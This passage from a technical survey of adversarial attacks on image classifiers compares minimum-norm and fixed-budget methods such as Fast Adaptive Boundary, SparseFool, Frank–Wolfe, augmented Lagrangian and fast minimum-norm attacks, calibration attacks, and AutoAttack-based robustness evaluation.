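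| ViT-B | 0% | 84.8% | 70.6% | 59.6% |
| DeiT-S | 5.3% | 97.8% | 93.1% | 75.0% |

The earlier attacks failed completely at K = 15 and K = 20. For a single target, QuadAttacK and the earlier attacks performed about equally well, with success rates near 99% or above.

ResNet-50's result at K = 20 shows that the first step can succeed while the second fails. The network's last layer receives 2,048 features and the programme has only 999 inequalities, so a suitable feature vector exists for every order unless the weights are degenerate. Three quarters of the attacks still failed, though some may have failed only because 60 optimisation steps were too few.

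The perturbations also grow with K. On ResNet-50, the mean L2 norm was 1.44 for one target, 5.06 for ten and 7.74 for twenty. These are loose upper bounds on the required perturbation. When Paniagua and colleagues allowed nine searches of 60 steps with different weights, the mean for ten targets fell from 5.06 to 1.94. An evaluator who measured robustness with the setting that used less computation would have overstated the required perturbation by a factor of at least 2.6.

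QuadAttacK is slow because it solves a quadratic programme at every step. On ResNet-50, it ran 2.5 steps per second and adversarial distillation ran 32, so a comparison at equal steps favours QuadAttacK. It still led when the running times were closer. For ten targets, distillation reached a 20% success rate with nine searches of 60 steps, which take about 17 seconds at 32 steps per second, while QuadAttacK reached 99.8% in about 24 seconds.

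### Changing the confidence and keeping the label

Some attacks leave the predicted class alone and change only its probability. This matters where people act on a classifier's confidence, for example by sending uncertain medical scans to a doctor. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, define two basic forms for a predicted class k. The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − p_k, and the underconfidence attack minimises

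p_k − max_{j≠k} p_j

Both require k to remain the predicted class, which is a convex constraint in the logits.

In the logits, raising p_k is a convex problem but lowering it is not, just as a lower bound on a probability is a convex constraint and an upper bound is not. The underconfidence loss avoids this difficulty by comparing class k only with its strongest rival. The loss reaches zero when the two classes tie, so the attack searches for the decision boundary and stops just before crossing it. At a tie, p_k can still be almost 0.5, although with K classes it could fall as low as 1/K without changing the label.

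This difference affects the worst-case expected calibration error that Obadinma and colleagues derive. This error is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Obadinma and colleagues combine the two attacks, raising confidence on wrong answers and lowering it on right ones, and show that the error can then reach 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. With 100 classes and 90% accuracy, that is 0.991. If the attack lowers confidence on right answers only to 0.5, in a two-way tie, the error is 0.55.

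Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, raise or lower the cross-entropy of the true or predicted class under the same constraint. These attacks leave every predicted label unchanged, so measuring robust accuracy cannot detect them. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a budget of 2/255 increased the calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%. On an adversarially trained network, the error rose less, from 9.03% to 13.54%.

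Emde and colleagues also look for a certificate. They start from a classifier with a proven range for each prediction's confidence and a proof that its label won't change. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness, is worst when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong prediction has the highest.

The worst-case calibration error is harder to find than the worst-case Brier score because gaps between confidence and correctness can cancel within a group. Suppose a group contains one right and one wrong answer, each with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8. The Brier score is worst when the right answer has confidence 0.6 and the wrong one 0.8, which gives an average confidence of 0.7 against an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.2. Setting both to 0.8 gives a larger gap of 0.3. Since a change in confidence can also move a prediction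 to another group, Emde and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer programme that chooses a group and a confidence for each prediction.

The programme lets each confidence take any value in its range, even if no perturbed images produce those values together. Its exact maximum would therefore be a valid upper bound on the calibration error under attack. The solver finds only an approximate maximum, which may be too low, so the paper calls the result an approximate certificate.

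## Repeated linearisation and solvers that keep the non-convex constraint, 2018 to 2026

A poor linearisation does less harm if the attacker replaces it often. DeepFool already computes new gradients after every step, but it ignores the limits on pixel values and never moves back towards the original image. Several later attacks correct these faults by solving a better convex problem at each step. Others keep the non-convex constraint, apply a general optimisation method to the network itself, and use the local solution it finds.

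### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein introduced this attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It works for the L1, L2 and maximum norms, and each round has four steps:

1. Linearise the margin over every rival at the current image, and choose the rival with the smallest first-order distance.
2. On that rival's linearised boundary, find the valid image closest to the current image and the valid image closest to the original. Hein and Andriushchenko's sorting method solves both problems exactly. If the boundary contains no valid image, take the corner of the pixel box nearest to it.
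3. Move to a weighted average of the two points.
4. If the network now gives a wrong answer, record the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, then go 10% of the way back to the original image.

The weight on the point found from the original image is

α = min(d_current / (d_current + d_original), α_max)

where the two distances run from each image to its own projection. Croce and Hein set α_max to only 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the gradients come from the current image and may not hold as far away as the original. The attack also lengthens each projection by 5% to help it cross the real boundary.

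In the earlier two-pixel example, DeepFool's second step gave the perturbation (−0.28, 0.35), with length 0.448. The point on the same linearised boundary closest to the original image is (−0.347, 0.260), with length 0.434. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack computes both points. The distances to the boundary from the current iterate and the original image are 0.05 and 0.434, so α reaches its cap of 0.1, and the weighted average is (−0.287, 0.341), with length 0.446. The gain is small, but the attack continues where DeepFool would stop. If the boundary is flat and we ignore the 5% overshoot, each further round removes 18% of the perturbation's component along the boundary, and after ten more rounds the length is 0.434.

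At the end, the attack searches the line between its best adversarial example and the original image for the point where the margin reaches zero. It can then restart from a random point at half the best distance found so far.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the margin and its gradient by the same factor, so the linearised boundary does not move. Croce and Hein showed the benefit of this invariance on a CIFAR-10 network with badly scaled logits. Robust accuracy was 90.2% under projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by a million lowered it to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack lowered it to 0.3% without rescaling.

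They conclude that the attack resists gradient masking because only the gradient's direction matters, but this is too broad. The distance to the linearised boundary depends on the margin divided by the gradient's norm, so a gradient that is too small for its margin still puts the boundary too far away. This happens with the margin 1 − t² near t = 0. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect the attack, but it can fail against a staircase function that makes every gradient zero.

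The next table shows the average robust accuracy under each attack for six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. The number in brackets is the largest gap, in percentage points, between that attack and the best one in any single case. The linearised attack in the first column is DeepFool for the maximum norm and L2, and SparseFool for L1.

| Norm | DeepFool or SparseFool | Projected gradient descent, 100 restarts | Fast Adaptive Boundary, 10 restarts | Fast Adaptive Boundary, 100 restarts |
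|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 58.8% (78.1) | 46.1% (10.7) | 46.2% (20.3) | 45.5% (17.1) |
| L2 | 56.1% (91.4) | 44.9% (64.8) | 36.4% (8.4) | 35.6% (1.6) |
| L1 | 64.5% (95.9) | 49.5% (74.0) | 33.3% (21.8) | 29.5% (1.6) |

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack's advantage is large in L1 and L2 and negligible in the maximum norm. But on a simplified version of ImageNet, projected gradient descent did slightly better in the maximum norm and L2, by 0.9 and 1.5 points respectively. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack returns a distance, so one run covers every budget. On MNIST, it took 161 seconds for 1,000 images with ten restarts, while projected gradient descent took 3,825 seconds for five budgets with 100 restarts.

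The standard version needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein therefore added a version that linearises the margin over one chosen rival class per run.

### Changing only a few pixels

Some attackers want to change as few pixels as possible. Minimising that number is NP-hard, so *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) minimises the convex L1 norm instead. Without limits on pixel values, the solution to the linearised L1 problem changes a single value, which usually ends up outside the valid range.

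Modas and colleagues tested how clipping to the valid range affects an L1 version of DeepFool on VGG-16, an ImageNet network. Before clipping, the perturbations fooled the network on almost every image and changed only 0.037% of the pixels on average. After clipping, they fooled it on only 13% of images. Clipping after each step did not help either, probably because the attack kept selecting values that were already at their limits.

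SparseFool runs the L2 version of DeepFool to find a point on the decision boundary and computes the margin's gradient there. It then approximates the boundary by the flat surface through that point. It moves the original image to this surface by changing one value at a time within the pixel limits, as Hein and Andriushchenko's L1 solution does. If the real network still gives the original label, the attack repeats these steps from the new image.

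Taking the gradient at the boundary is sensible because the approximation has to be accurate there. However, each round after the first measures distance from the current image, and the attack stops at its first success. The attack can also be set to overshoot the boundary. For CIFAR-10, Modas and colleagues chose a target surface three times as far away as the estimated boundary, which made the attack succeed more often but changed more pixels.

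SparseFool changed 2.4 times fewer pixels than an earlier saliency-based attack on CIFAR-10 and ran 15.5 times faster. It is much less useful for measuring L1 robustness. In Croce and Hein's comparison, which used their own implementation, it left an average robust accuracy of 64.5%, more than twice what the best attack left.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) added a cap on the change to any single pixel value, on top of the L1 budget. Enforcing the cap at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attack's success than clipping the finished perturbation. When the cap is enforced during the attack, later steps can move the lost change to other pixels.

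One of their results also shows how far an attack can be from the optimum. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 increased one attack's success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. A cap only removes options, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples that were available to it.

### Frank–Wolfe attacks and steps that go in circles

Repeated linearisation also works with a fixed budget. A Frank–Wolfe attack linearises the loss J at the current perturbation, finds the point v in the allowed ball that maximises the linearised loss, and moves part of the way there:

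δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv, with γ = 2/(k + 2) at step k = 0, 1, 2, …

The ball is convex, so an average of two points in it is also in it, and the attack needs no projection. In the maximum norm, v is the fast gradient sign perturbation, and because γ is 1 at step 0, the first step is the same as the fast gradient sign method. In the L1 norm, v changes one input value by the full radius of the ball, so after k steps the perturbation has at most k non-zero values.

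Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared Frank–Wolfe attacks with projected gradient descent under L1 budgets. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% accuracy, ten Frank–Wolfe steps at the largest budget lowered accuracy to 92.08% and changed an average of 2.8 of the 3,072 values per image. Projected gradient descent lowered accuracy to 94.19% and changed 2,957 values. Adding momentum to Frank–Wolfe, or steps away from bad earlier choices, made almost no difference.

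Korotkova and Katrutsa conclude that the plain Frank–Wolfe attack is the strongest of those they tested. The evidence is weak because no attack lowered accuracy much. Their largest L1 budget was 64/255, or about 0.25, while the usual L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12. Their version of projected gradient descent spread this budget over nearly every value, which works poorly under an L1 constraint. For a vision transformer, the paper prints the same accuracies after ten Frank–Wolfe steps as for the other CIFAR-10 network, apparently through a copying error. After five steps, the attack had lowered the transformer's accuracy only from 97.28% to 97.21%.

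Projected gradient descent can also fail to settle. In the maximum norm, its ordinary version takes sign steps of a fixed size. If the loss has its peak just outside the allowed box, these steps can jump back and forth between two points on either side of it. Each step depends only on the current image, so an attack that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same cycle forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the attack when an image repeats, which gives the same robust accuracy as the full run with up to 96% fewer steps. A repeated image proves that this run will never succeed, but a run with a different starting point or step size might.

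### Adjusting the multiplier during the attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the network's real logits in its objective, but it repeats the whole optimisation for each penalty weight. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, adjust the weight during a single run. They solve

minimise D(x + δ, x) subject to h(x + δ) < 0

where D is any differentiable measure of distance and h is the difference of logits ratio with its sign reversed. At each step, the attack moves the pixels down the gradient of D + P(h) and clips them to their valid range. The penalty is

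P(h) = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6 if h ≥ 0

P(h) = μh / (1 − ρh) if h < 0

The multiplier μ sets the weight of the constraint, and ρ controls how quickly the penalty steepens. The slope of P at the current h provides the next estimate of the multiplier:

μ_new = μ + 2μρh + ρ²h²/2 if h ≥ 0

μ_new = μ / (1 − ρh)² if h < 0

With μ = ρ = 1, a correct prediction with h = 0.5 gives an estimate of 2.125, and an incorrect prediction with h = −0.5 gives 0.44. The constraint therefore gains weight while the network is right and loses weight once it is wrong, so the attack can then shrink the perturbation.

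Ordinary augmented Lagrangian methods solve the inner problem almost completely before they update the multiplier μ. Rony and colleagues found this too slow, so they update μ at every step. Because the estimates of μ then fluctuate, they smooth them. When the attack runs for 1,000 steps, they set μ to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the new estimate. On one MNIST image, smoothing reduced the final L2 perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, the attack also increases ρ by 20% if it has not yet found an adversarial example and h has fallen by less than 5%.

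One penalty weight cannot suit every image, as the linearised problem shows. With the plain margin as the constraint, the smallest perturbation has size m/‖g‖_*, so each unit of margin adds 1/‖g‖_* to the distance. This rate is the correct multiplier, and it depends on the gradient. Rony and colleagues point out that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and models. When the attack converges to a smooth part of the boundary away from the pixel limits, the gradients of the distance and the constraint balance. An L2 perturbation is then perpendicular to the boundary, which DeepFool's perturbations often are not. A local minimum also meets this condition, so meeting it does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

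The table gives the median perturbation and, in brackets, the success rate. Each figure is a geometric mean over three or four models. Each attack took 1,000 steps, except Carlini and Wagner's, which took up to nine runs of 1,000 steps.

| Attack | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L2 | ImageNet, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian | 1.61 (100%) | 0.38 (100%) | 0.35 (100%) | 12.10 (100%) |
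| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 1.77 (96%) | 0.41 (100%) | 0.35 (99%) | 8.88 (89%) |
| Fast minimum-norm | 1.77 (96%) | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.36 (99.6%) | 7.58 (94%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | – (40%) | 0.40 (100%) | 0.57 (99.8%) | – |

The augmented Lagrangian attack is the only one that always succeeded, but in L1 on ImageNet its median perturbation is 60% larger than the fast minimum-norm attack's. Rony and colleagues remark that the competing attacks' smaller medians come with lower success rates. The lower success rates do not explain the gap, because the median includes each failed attack as an image that withstands every budget, so failures can only raise it.

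The method needs only the gradient of D, so it also works with measures of visible colour difference, for which the projections in the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack would be impractical. It can also handle additional constraints. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) attacks classifiers of loan applications and network traffic, whose features must stay consistent with each other. It gives the misclassification constraint and each feature constraint a separate multiplier and penalty weight.

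### Primal-dual and fast minimum-norm attacks

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the choice of weight as a game. At every step, one player changes the image to reduce the perturbation's size plus a weighted penalty, and the other changes the weight to increase this total while the network still classifies the image correctly. The penalty is log(1 + exp(m)), where m is the logit margin. Its slope is close to 1 when the network is confident in the correct class, so, unlike the cross-entropy, it does not saturate there.

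The L1 and maximum norms have kinks, where an ordinary gradient step works poorly. For these norms, the attack uses a proximal step, which minimises the norm plus the squared distance from the current perturbation. In L1, this moves each pixel change towards zero by the same amount and sets changes smaller than that amount to zero.

The attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* has no penalty term. It keeps a budget ε, takes a gradient step that lowers the margin, and returns the perturbation to the ball of size ε. Until its first success, it sets the budget from the first-order distance at the current point:

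ε = ‖δ‖ + m / ‖∇m‖_*

Afterwards, the attack reduces ε by a small percentage whenever the current image fools the network and increases it by the same percentage whenever it does not. The percentage shrinks over the run so that the attack settles. The attack uses the linearisation only to estimate how far to search, and testing images on the real network soon corrects a bad estimate.

They do not correct a bad direction. In the one-dimensional network from the first section, the first budget from x = 0.1 is 1.9 and the gradient points right, so the attack settles near x = 2 and misses the adversarial input at −0.5. The attack can also start from an image of another class, after a binary search for the boundary between that image and the original. Starting from x = −1 would lead it to −0.5.

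### An interior-point solver

Parker and colleagues used IPOPT, a general solver for smooth non-convex problems, to attack MNIST classifiers:

minimise ‖x − x_ref‖₁ subject to p = network(x) and p_t ≥ 0.6

where x_ref is the original image. The networks have tanh or sigmoid units because the solver needs second derivatives. Parker and colleagues wrote the problem in two ways. The full-space formulation gives the solver a variable for every unit in the network and a constraint for every layer. The reduced-space formulation hides the inside of the network. The solver sees only its inputs, outputs and derivatives, which separate software can compute on a graphics processor (GPU).

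| Network parameters | Full-space, CPU | Reduced-space, CPU | Reduced-space, with GPU | Size of perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167,000 | 19 s | 3 s | 2 s | 3.3 in all three |
| 1 million | 348 s | 4 s | 4 s | 3.3 in all three |
| 5 million | 11,536 s | 10 s | 5 s | 6.1, 5.9, 5.9 |
| 18 million | over 5 hours | 63 s | 12 s | –, 4.7, 4.8 |
| 70 million | over 5 hours | 58 s | 8 s | –, 2.0, 2.0 |
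| 274 million | over 5 hours | 45 s | 3 s | –, 5.3, 5.3 |

Both formulations describe the same problem, so a solver that found the global optimum would return the same size each time. The results of 6.1 and 5.9 for the network with 5 million parameters suggest that at least one run stopped at a local solution. For the network with 18 million parameters, even switching from CPU to GPU changed the result, probably because rounding differences changed the solver's path. Even when results agree, all the runs may have reached the same local solution rather than the global one.

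The solver keeps the real constraint but linearises it at every step. It solves a system of linear equations built from the constraint's first derivatives and the curvature of the Lagrangian, which combines the objective with the weighted constraints. It repeats this until the real constraint holds to within a small tolerance. DeepFool also recomputes its gradients at each step, but it doesn't use curvature and stops as soon as the label changes.

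Computing the second derivatives took 72% of the solution time for the largest network, even with a GPU. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the matrix of second derivatives has about 307,000 distinct entries. For a colour image with 150,528 values, it would have about 11 billion. The optima are also not distances to the decision boundary, because requiring a target probability of 0.6 is stricter than requiring the target class to be the most probable.

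### AutoAttack and its single budget

Different attacks fail on different images, so evaluators usually run several. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, has become the standard choice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed perturbation budget.

An evaluator who sees a high robust accuracy there can't tell whether the model is strong or the attacks were weak. AttackBench, an earlier benchmark of individual attacks, partly addresses this by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in a pool has found. These distances form the "attack frontier". An attack's optimality index compares the area under the attack's robust accuracy curve with the area under the frontier's curve, and equals 100% if the two curves coincide.

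Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest distances in the pool are 1 for the first image and 3 for the second. One attack finds distances of 2 and 3. Up to a budget of 3, the area under the frontier's curve is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the area under the attack's curve is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. The largest possible area is 3, so the attack's index is (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 2), or 50%.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

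Scionis and colleagues use this index to build ensembles of attacks. They used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. They chose the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on the other 13. They measure computation in queries, each of which is one forward or backward pass through the model. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack increases the average index most per added query, until it has allocated 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image.

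The pool contains seven solvers, each with targeted runs and most with random restarts. One is a new minimum-norm version of Croce and Hein's self-adjusting projected gradient descent. It takes its starting radius from the first-order distance, then adjusts the radius much as the fast minimum-norm attack does. The table shows how the largest ensembles divide their 12,000 queries. A dash means the pool has no version of the solver for that norm.

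| Solver | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, both versions | 3,200 | 2,700 | 6,100 | 3,500 |
| Minimum-norm projected gradient descent | – | 9,000 | 2,900 | 7,500 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | – | 0 | 3,000 | – |
| Fast minimum-norm | 300 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Decoupled direction and norm | – | – | 0 | – |
| σ-zero, an L0 attack | 8,500 | – | – | – |

The pool has no attack that steps to a linearised boundary, such as DeepFool or the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, so the table cannot show whether the greedy procedure would have chosen the latter. In the pool, only the fast minimum-norm attack and the new version of projected gradient descent use the first-order distance, and they use it only as a starting radius.

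AutoAttack does not return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. In L2, the 4,000-query ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13 held-out models and trailed by 0.13 points on the other. A single AutoAttack evaluation at the usual L2 perturbation budget used up to 7,006 queries on these models. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or exceeded AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in the maximum norm.

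The results are less one-sided at AutoAttack's budgets. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models in L2 and on 10 in L1, but on only 5 in the maximum norm, where AutoAttack led by an average of just 0.2 percentage points. The largest difference was in L2 on an ImageNet model, whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Since every success is a real adversarial example, AutoAttack overstated that model's robustness by at least 4.8 points.

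### Upper bounds and a frontier that can move

Every distance in these comparisons comes from a real adversarial example, so each one, including the smallest in a pool, is an upper bound on the true minimum distance. More queries can lower the estimated robust accuracy curve but cannot raise it.

An index near 100% means that an ensemble comes close to the best result in its pool, but that result may still be far from the true minimum. In the one-dimensional network, if every attack followed the gradient from 0.1, the frontier would be at a distance of 1.9 and each attack would score 100%, although the true distance is 0.6. Adding a better attack also lowers the scores of the old ones. If a new attack reduced the distance for the first image in the two-image example from 1 to 0.5, the index of the attack that scored 50% would fall to 40%.

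All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. AutoAttack has an advantage against such defences because one of its four attacks needs no gradients.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries when comparing two defences. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries lies below the established defence's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one. Their example compares two CIFAR-10 models in the maximum norm, and they conclude that the new one is less robust at every perturbation size. More queries could only lower the new model's curve, but the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new model's. The conclusion is probably right because the gap between the two models is so large, but proving it would require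 a lower bound on the established model's robustness, which no attack can provide.
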